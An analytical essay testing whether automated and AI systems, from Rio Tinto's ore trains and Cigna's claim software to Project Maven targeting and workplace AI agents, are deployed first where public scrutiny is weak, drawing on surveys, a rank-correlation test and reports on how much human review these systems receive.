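By the usual account, driverless trains carried passengers before they carried freight. Kobe, in Japan, opened a driverless passenger line in 1981, and Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. Commuters on both could look out of the front window and see that nobody was driving. Rio Tinto first ran a loaded iron ore train without a driver in the Pilbara on 10 July 2018, about 35 years after the Lille metro opened. By that October, its trains were averaging 34 driverless journeys a day (Railway Age's *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation*), and the company finished converting the 1,700 km network in December.

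Automation was easier for city metros, which run short, identical trains on tracks that tunnels, viaducts and fences keep clear of people and other traffic. The first driverless ore train weighed 28,000 tonnes and travelled more than 280 km. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* mentions 42 public level crossings on the network, where a train might meet a car. Metros also gain more from removing drivers, because a busy line needs a train every few minutes, while one ore train driver can move a shipload of rock in a few trips.

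Rio Tinto's driverless trucks and trains offer a neater comparison than Kobe and Lille. Both operate in the same desert, where the public sees little of either, yet the trucks came almost ten years earlier. The company had proposed the trains at about the time the trucks arrived. It needed a regulator's approval for them, which it received in May 2018, two months before the first loaded run. The trains thus faced substantial scrutiny despite their low visibility, and since the trucks were equally hard to see, visibility can't explain the gap.

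The claim that metros came first also needs qualifying, because driverless freight on short private lines is older than driverless metros. The Muskingum Electric Railroad in Ohio began using automated trains in 1968 to haul coal from a mine to a power station. London's Post Office had sent mail through its own tunnels in driverless trains since 1927, although staff in control cabins directed each movement, so these were closer to remote control than to autonomy. The Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* lists "World-first automated rail network" among its opening points, but the text below limits this to heavy-haul, long-distance railways.

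Automated freight trains, the hidden case, came 13 years before automated passenger trains if the Ohio line counts, but 35 years after them if only long-distance ore trains count. The Ohio line and the ore lines differ in how much open country a train has to cross. The railways therefore support the argument that automation comes first where it is easiest better than they support either view about visibility.

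### Refusing a claim and prescribing a cream

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims with the help of a system called PxDx. The software checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. If they weren't, it passed the claim to one of the company's doctors, who could refuse a whole batch without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

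Cigna had adopted PxDx more than a decade before the report. It ranked as decision support on the ladder of autonomy because a doctor formally signed each refusal, but at 1.2 seconds a claim, the signature added very little to the software's output.

AI that prescribes medicine to patients arrived much later and under much closer supervision. On 5 October 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

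The Utah pilot increases the AI's autonomy in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each of the AI's prescriptions before it takes effect. For the next 400, prescriptions take effect at once and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample, and most prescriptions take effect with no individual review. Everyone involved can know in advance which stage the system is in, and a regulator can stop it from moving to the next one. For ten years, nobody outside Cigna had comparable information about PxDx.

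The main confounder is the technology. Simple programs have long been able to compare codes with a list, but only recently could one assess a patient well enough to prescribe. The law also differs, because only licensed professionals may prescribe and Nolla needed the state's permission to begin. The two jobs are also less alike than driving a truck and driving a taxi, so this pair is the loosest match of the four.

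It does, however, come close to the comparison proposed earlier, between a watched field with minor mistakes and a hidden one where outsiders bear most of the damage. The wrong acne cream may irritate someone's skin. A wrongly refused claim can leave a patient with a large bill, but it saves the insurer money and costs it nothing unless the patient appeals. An insurer cautious about all serious harm would probably have been slow to let software drive refusals. Cigna was quick to do so, which suggests that its caution depended on who would bear the harm. The difference in technology prevents a firmer conclusion.

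### What people had heard of

It is easy to pick pairs that suit an argument, so a test that ranks many uses of AI at once would be more convincing. Such a test needs a measure of visibility, and two surveys come close to providing one. *How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain about 17 uses of AI in November and December 2022. To keep the survey short, researchers asked each person about only nine of the uses. For each one, they asked whether the person had heard "before today" of AI being used for that purpose.

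In the first survey, awareness ranged from 93% for unlocking a phone with one's face to 19% for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. For the second, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, 3,513 people across the United Kingdom answered questions about eight uses of AI in October and November 2024. This time 93% had heard of driverless cars and 18% had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility. Unlike the first survey, the second covered Northern Ireland and deliberately included extra people on low incomes and from some ethnic minorities. The researchers adjusted for this but still advise caution about comparing the two years.

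People can hear of a technology without being able to see it in use, so the surveys measure a mixture of visibility and salience. No driverless taxi service was operating in Britain in 2022, yet 92% of people knew about driverless cars. That awareness must have come largely from the news. In 2024, AI for scoring loan applications and robots that care for the sick or elderly were equally familiar, at 24% each, although lenders have scored borrowers by computer for decades and care robots are still rare.

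Advertising shows another weakness. The 2022 survey classed targeted advertising among the visible and commonplace uses, and 87% of people had heard of it for consumer products. But people can know that they see targeted adverts across the internet without knowing about the auctions behind them, so awareness of a use is a poor guide to awareness of the decisions it involves.

For some uses, people can't tell whether AI has been used on them. In the 2022 survey, 11% of those asked about AI in welfare assessment reported personal experience of it. In 2024 the researchers dropped the question about personal experience for most uses because people would probably find it hard to answer. That difficulty is a fair sign of low visibility, arguably a better one than the percentage who have heard of a system.

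### A small rank test

With those limits in mind, the 2022 awareness figures can be compared with the year each use became widely available. The dates in the table come from specific events. In 1989 the American company Fair Isaac introduced a general credit score that lenders could share. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on breast scans. iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, and in 2017 Apple released the iPhone X, which unlocks by recognising its owner's face. The date for driverless cars is that of Waymo's public launch.

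The date used for welfare eligibility is 2007, when Indiana's system started in its first counties. Using the 2006 contract date instead would not change the order.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it, 2022 | First wide use | Awareness rank | Date rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | 35% | 1989 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cancer scans | 34% | 1998 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 89% | 2002 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
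| Welfare eligibility | 19% | 2007 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Face unlock on phones | 93% | 2017 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverless cars | 92% | 2020 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of uses, d is the difference between a use's two ranks, and Σd² is the total of the squared differences. The last column adds up to 16, so

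ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54

Uses are ordered by awareness, from least to best known, and by date, from earliest to latest. A positive figure therefore means less familiar uses tended to come first, as the order claim predicts.

Six cases are too few to rule out chance. Six dates can be arranged in 720 ways, and 107 of those give a correlation of 0.54 or more, so a result at least this favourable to the claim would turn up about 15% of the time if awareness and timing were unrelated. With six cases, the correlation would need to be about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test, counting strong correlations in either direction.

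### How easily the result moves

Adding one case can almost eliminate the correlation. In 2022, 32% of people had heard of robotic care assistants, which are not yet in wide use. Putting them last in the order of dates raises Σd² to 52 and reduces the correlation to 0.07. The original six included only uses with dates, which excluded every little-known use that had not yet spread, and those are the cases that count against the claim.

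Adding targeted advertising instead moves the figure the other way, to 0.64 for the seven uses. This calculation puts advertising at 87% and dates it to 2009, when Google relaunched its exchange with real-time auctions. Someone could therefore add advertising to support the claim or care robots to weaken it, and have a respectable reason for either choice.

The systems also differ in how autonomous they are. The 1998 software for breast scans drew a radiologist's attention to part of an image, and the radiologist made the diagnosis. If the test counted only systems that act without a person's approval, cancer scans would move from second place to last among the original six, and the correlation would fall to 0.09. Indiana's system has a similar problem, since state employees formally made the decisions. Mixing levels of autonomy in one list makes fields with long histories of decision support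 look like early adopters of autonomy.

The 2022 awareness figures were also collected after all six uses were on the market, when some had already become famous by being sold to millions of people. Hardly anyone could have heard of unlocking an iPhone with a face in 2010. Awareness can grow quickly. By the 2024 survey, only two years after ChatGPT's release, 61% of people had heard of large language models. The 2022 figures therefore partly reflect what kind of product each use became.

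The survey and the dates also come from different countries. The survey covers Britain, but all six dates are American, and British lenders, hospitals and benefit offices could have adopted automation in a different order.

### Systems that nobody finds

Hidden systems tend to enter the public record late. PxDx was in use by early 2013 at the latest, but anyone relying on news reports would have dated it to 2023. Suppose a researcher added it to the six uses and assumed that it was the least known of them, which is a guess because neither survey asked about it. The correlation would be 0.36, which is weak support for the claim, if the researcher dated PxDx to 2012, but −0.04, which is no support, if they used the date the public found out.

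Some hidden systems never enter the public record. An insurer or a ministry may use a program for fifteen years, replace it and delete the files without any outsider learning that it existed. If many such systems started early, every test based on public records understates how far ahead unseen fields are. The Ohio coal trains are a mild example, since they were never secret but are obscure enough for a government to announce a "world first" fifty years later with little risk of objection.

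This bias can also hide evidence against the claim. Journalists rarely report that an obscure office still does everything by hand, so a department that has kept its clerks is as easy to miss as one that secretly replaced them. Because exposés are about software, the known examples from hidden fields will mostly be automated ones, which makes those fields look more automated than they are.

### A better test

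A stronger study would start with a list of tasks rather than a list of AI systems. The researcher could draw tasks at random from an official catalogue of occupations, which would include many that people still do. Raters would then score how easily an outsider could have observed each task, and how much newspapers wrote about it, in a year before anyone had automated it. These raters would not know which tasks were later automated. Separate raters would score how hard the task was for software, how much a mistake harmed the operator, and how much it harmed other people.

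The study would also need to define deployment the same way for every task, for example as the first year that software made a tenth of the decisions in a given country without a person approving them. For many hidden systems, the researcher could give only a range of years. The researcher would need about 25 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.54, and several times as many to separate visibility from ease of automation and the seriousness of errors, because the three tend to go together.

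Tasks that people still do shouldn't simply go last, as the care robots did above. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use survival models to deal with it. A simple version for automation would be

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(aV + bD + cE)

Here h(t) is the chance that a task people still control in year t passes to software that year, and h₀(t) is the background chance, which rises as technology improves. V is the task's visibility, D its difficulty and E the operator's error cost. The study would estimate a, b and c from the data. If a were −0.7, for instance, each extra point of visibility would halve the yearly chance of automation for tasks of equal difficulty and error cost. If a were near zero, visibility would have little or no effect of its own, even if hidden fields were often automated first. The study would count a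 task that is still manual as not yet automated, without guessing when it will be.

Undiscovered systems are harder to account for, but ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they have missed could help. Two teams would search the same fields separately, one through purchasing records and the other through confidential interviews with staff. Suppose the first team found 20 automated systems, the second found 30, and 10 were on both lists. The second team would have found half of the first team's systems, so its 30 are probably about half of the total. The estimated total would be 60, including 20 that neither team had found. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every system is equally easy to find. But an organisation that keeps a system out of its purchasing records may also tell its staff not to discuss it, so the true number would probably be higher than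 60.

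## Military targeting support

Most military software is secret, but Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find targets, has drawn intense public attention twice. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and in 2026 it became known for its role in American strikes on Iran. Researchers can therefore examine what changed once people outside the Pentagon took an interest.

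### From drone footage to a choice of weapons

Drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. Targeting-support software searches the images for objects such as vehicles, combines the results with radar and other intelligence, and suggests ways to attack what it finds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the programme's main platform works. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen. When the user selects it, the software proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons, and the user can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel needs. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

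Maven counts as decision support because a person formally orders each strike, but software now does much of the work before that order. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers counted six points in the targeting process that involved a person. She said that when she did her reporting in 2023 and 2024, software was replacing the person at three of these points, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor.

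The remaining human decisions can be quick. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer working this way still formally makes the decision, but the software supplies most of its content, as with the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in 1.2 seconds.

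### Why Somalia?

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, and its deputy secretary, Robert Work, wanted the software in real use by the end of the year. The team took it to Somalia, where American forces were fighting the Islamist group Al Shabaab. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because "if it went wrong, it wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, Colin Carroll, who worked on fitting the software into military systems, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

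This is the most direct evidence so far that people chose where to deploy a system by considering who might object. But they may have been worried about objections from generals rather than the public, since the project was meeting strong resistance inside the armed services. Manson also gave a more mundane reason, that someone on the team knew a commander in Somalia. And Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, December 2017, even though both wars received much more news coverage. So Somalia's obscurity may have influenced the choice of a first site, but Maven arrived there at most a few weeks before it reached Iraq and Syria.

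The first version examined each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and the operators soon disconnected it. They began to change their minds after a team member came to help them adjust it and an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong. This error rate was tolerable because analysts could ignore a bad detection, but it would not have been tolerable in a weapon that fired by itself.

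It is unclear whether Maven made American strikes in Somalia more dangerous for civilians. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post by Bot Mutiny, summarises figures from Airwars, which records civilian casualties. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, or 0.39 per strike. In the next two years, it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, or 0.52 per strike. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

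An operator can face very minor consequences for hitting the wrong person. In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the commander on the ground called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat who said they had been driving home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, with Manson's book. Under the deployment rule, both the direct cost and the chance of publicity were low, although the harm was severe.

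### What Google's withdrawal changed

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on Maven, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP. Google declined to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later.

The protest led to a change of supplier, but the military kept using Google's software for a while. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Meanwhile, Maven's director, Colonel Drew Cukor, had asked Palantir, a data analysis company, to build a platform that would display everything in one place. Maven was already in use at more than 60 sites in 2018.

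Maven was less visible in 2020 partly because of the publicity it had received in 2018. Not long after the protest, the government exempted the programme from reporters' freedom of information requests, and its budget is classified.

There are some signs that Maven was delayed. In August 2021 an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and one member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not held the project back. He had an obvious reason to blame Google, and nobody can know whether an algorithm would have prevented the mistake. In 2022 an official complained that Congress was obstructing Maven's transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*), but the Pentagon was then dividing the programme between different offices. Poor software seems a more likely cause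 of the slow start, since Manson described it as "extremely shonky" for years after Somalia.

Maven spread faster once it proved useful. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American army corps used it to find possible targets and pass them to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day. A five-year contract in 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five of the US military's main commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

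### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the platform in late 2024, so that users could query its data in ordinary English. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to renegotiate its contract with the company. It wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove previously accepted terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then named the company a "supply chain risk", a label that requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, with results that CSIS describes as mixed.

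According to Manson, the Pentagon said that it does not conduct mass domestic surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. The company did not object to military work in general. It had entered a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though the Pentagon did not select it.

As with Google, other companies were willing to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply their models for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that depending on one supplier had made it hard to replace Anthropic quickly, and said the department would never depend on just one again. A future supplier that objects to how the military uses its model will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

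The dispute had little to do with letting outsiders see more of what Maven did. Manson pointed out that no supplier can fully see how the military uses its tools in a classified setting. Anthropic could refuse contract terms but not inspect each use to check whether the Pentagon kept to the ones they had agreed on.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, shortly after the dispute became public. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's count of targets in the first 38 days. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. He stated that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

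| Period in 2026 | Targets | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS | More than 1,000 |
| 96 hours during the war | 2,000 | Pentagon AI chief, under oath | 500 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | White House | About 340 |

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, but Manson told Hendrix that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI". The size of the force and prewar plans would also have affected the number.

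A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each one depends on how many people shared the work. The military has not said how many people checked the targets or how long they took. In a hypothetical case where 50 officers each worked a 12-hour shift, with one officer to a target, each target would get 36 minutes. With five officers, each would get less than four minutes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to AFP on how Maven had performed.

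The number of users gives a better idea of whether attention slowed the programme. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported 20,000 active users in May 2025, citing the head of the intelligence agency that helped run Maven. In Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by that September. The number was doubling about every six months before the dispute and the war, and took eight months at most to double again. Percentage growth may have slowed slightly, but the programme gained about 6,000 users a month in 2026, up from fewer than 4,000 a month before.

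Mazol credited the war for the increase. Some new users may do logistics or other work unrelated to targeting, so the figures measure the platform's spread, not how many decisions it influences. They still make it unlikely that publicity held Maven back. In March 2026, while the bombing was under way and Maven's role was in the news, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

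The publicity may have changed how Palantir sells it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's emphasis on protecting civilians as preparation for a divided Washington.

### The argument over speed

Commanders want faster targeting because an enemy can move, hide or shoot first. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war, said AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cukor argued that the main benefit was more time to think. Before such tools, he said, intelligence staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

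Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed American forces firing on their own side in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". The available test results do not justify that much confidence. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%. The software has improved since, but the military has not published comparable figures for the war in Iran.

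Critics doubt that the time saved goes into checking. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 argued that targeting could outpace people's ability to verify it. The pressure on human review is also increasing. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described a tool that uses AI agents and is intended to give commanders new targeting options within seconds.

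The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary assessment found that intelligence maps did not show it had become a school. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. According to Just Security, later reporting suggested that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

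Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI picks bad targets, but it is relevant to the argument for speed. Software that works from an old map will recommend the wrong building faster, and a person with more time might notice the playground. The military case for speed is strongest for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes and weaker for a building that will still be there the next day.

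### Reports that nobody has touched

Software already produces finished work without human review in one part of the process. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government, puts a standard label on some of its products showing that no person has worked on them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, announced the label in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him as saying that commanders and the president needed to know. According to ExecutiveGov, the label covers every such "machine-generated" product.

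This is the highest rung of the ladder for the decision to issue a report, but the report only informs the decision to strike, and an officer may or may not check it. The agency does not appear to be hiding the automation, since the label makes it easier to see, at least for the people who receive the reports, and Whitworth described it at a public conference.

His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), gave Congress a more conventional description in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, saying that analysts use Maven's computer vision to detect objects and sort images quickly. The agency expects the data it takes in to more than triple by 2032. Unless it hires many more analysts, a growing share of its reports will probably carry the label.

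### Israel's target lists

Before the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Israel's army was open about how quickly its software produced targets. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in an interview that a machine was producing 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The army later described one of its systems, the Gospel, on its website.

The public knew much less about Lavender, a system that identifies individuals as suspected militants, until the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

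The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the definitions in international law. Because the officers are anonymous and the army is secretive, outsiders cannot easily establish which account better describes normal practice. In both accounts a person reviewed Lavender's output before a strike, so the system was formally decision support. The accounts differ on whether that review typically took 20 seconds or was a proper examination, and therefore on how much autonomy the system had in practice.

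### Guns that fire by themselves

Some much older weapons have more autonomy than Maven. The US Navy began fitting its ships with the Phalanx gun in 1980. Once the crew switch it to automatic, its radar searches for incoming missiles, its computer determines whether an object is a threat, and the gun fires without human approval. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cross the gun's effective range of roughly 1.5 km in five seconds, so waiting for a person to approve each shot can be fatal. In 1987 the USS *Stark* had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

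The gun's job is also narrow. It targets small, fast objects heading towards the ship, usually over open water, where there are few other things to hit. Even so, during an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived, and navies kept using the guns.

Secrecy does not explain this, since the gun's white dome is visible on deck and its manufacturer advertises it. The same armed forces let this well-known weapon fire by itself but have kept a person in charge of strikes in the more secretive targeting system. This is the reverse of what we would expect if higher levels of autonomy were deployed first where scrutiny is weak. The comparison is not perfect, because a ship's crew that hesitates may die, so the navy gains far more from removing human approval than a planner choosing buildings would. But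 speed, a simple task and the small number of bystanders account for the difference without scrutiny playing a part. People who worked on Maven told Manson they expected the military to accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians.

### A rule for weapons and a gap for planning

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and last changed in 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a "human in the loop", though officials often promise that there will always be one. It exempts supervised defences such as Phalanx from its senior-level review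 when they target objects rather than people.

The directive focuses on weapons that select or attack targets. Software that helps planners draw up a target list can influence thousands of strikes without being a weapon in this sense. In 2026 members of the House of Representatives proposed using the annual defence bill to cover such software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to extend its rules to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired general, supported oversight but worried that Congress might be slow to relax restrictions as the technology improved.

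The Senate committee's version would write duties directly into law. Commanders would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, the military would keep records of how software selected targets, and failures and near misses would be logged in a central collection. The committee's version would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's budget request proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would test the systems.

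Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills behind these proposals specifies how much time or information a person needs for a meaningful review, or addresses the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds might therefore satisfy a requirement for human approval.

The proposals were still not law in October 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been preparing to use more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received a timetable for setting up the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete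 Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

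## Where AI agents work now: software, offices, procurement and AI companies

Unlike Project Maven, most AI agents do work that rarely makes headlines, such as fixing code, sorting documents and looking up records for colleagues. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers surveyed the engineers who build agents, sampled the actions agents took, and tracked downloads of the tools agents use. The results give some support to the claim that agents are deployed first where public scrutiny is weak, because agents are concentrated in work the public seldom sees. But the people who use agents there often supervise them closely.

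### Ten steps at a time

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams about their agents and ran an online survey from July to October 2025. They received 306 valid responses and analysed the 86 that concerned systems already in production or in a pilot. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields. Respondents could skip questions. Of the 67 who identified their system's main users, 52% named the organisation's own employees, 40% named outside customers, and the rest named other software.

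Those percentages amount to about 35 internal systems and 27 for customers, a gap that could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents at events about agents and through professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is weak evidence that most agents are internal. The interviews are better evidence about the order of deployment, since teams explained why they had started with their own colleagues.

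Of 60 systems in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent in a test environment where automatic checks examined the agent's changes before they reached the live system.

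Few of the engineers seemed mainly concerned with outside scrutiny. When asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. This fits the view that technical difficulty limits the use of agents more than publicity does. But worrying about regulators and newspapers may not be the engineers' job, and the question was about building agents rather than where to use them.

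### Nearly a million actions

To study what agents do, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from software its customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or searching a database. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified each call. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls.

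In the sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's work, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance because the agent was processing a message that someone had written. So at least about a quarter of the actions probably went ahead without anyone directing them. A person may have checked some of those later, which Anthropic could not see.

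Back-office work seems to have been a distant second to programming. Cosmic, a software company that summarised Anthropic's chart on its blog, put back-office automation at 9.1% of tool calls and finance and accounting at 4.0%. The first figure needs some caution because Anthropic wrote that no field outside coding made up more than a few percentage points, although its listed examples did not name back-office work. Counting tool calls also understates how widely offices use agents, since an agent repairing a program may edit dozens of files, while one paying an invoice may need only a few actions.

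People were less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found some human involvement in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, set more of the complex tasks.

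In a June 2026 follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Investors who use execution algorithms divide the work in much the same way. Simply counting decisions would overstate these agents' autonomy, because people kept most of the decisions that mattered most.

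Businesses also seem to delegate more than the public does. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in 77% of business use through its programming interface, the user handed over a task instead of working through it with the model. On its public chatbot, which runs the same models, the share was about 50%. Business use is also less visible to outsiders, so the gap fits the claim that autonomous systems are deployed first where scrutiny is weak, but it would probably exist even if outsiders could watch every request, because companies use the programming interface to build Claude into other software.

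### Tools anyone can download

The agent tools in Stein's catalogue are even more concentrated in programming. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of downloads. Stein used download figures for packages containing about 42,500 of the tools to estimate that tools for taking action had grown to 65% of use.

General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove most of that growth. It is harder for an observer to know what these tools are used for. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with control of a browser might be booking a meeting room or moving money. Most of the action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

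The catalogue also shows that a use can be visible and still attract almost no attention. In December 2024 a developer published an unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own version to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. The unofficial tool was on a public website months before millions of people had something similar. This supports the view that specialists get agents before consumers do, but secrecy can't have been the reason, because the specialists worked in the open.

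### Out of sight but supervised

Reid and colleagues consulted people from industry for their Australian report and found two main patterns. Companies used agents internally where staff could review the output or, for code, where a program could test it. They gave customer-facing agents routine, high-volume jobs and strict limits, such as having to refuse a question when no approved document contained the answer. Reid and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew what a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be useful for in dealing with the public.

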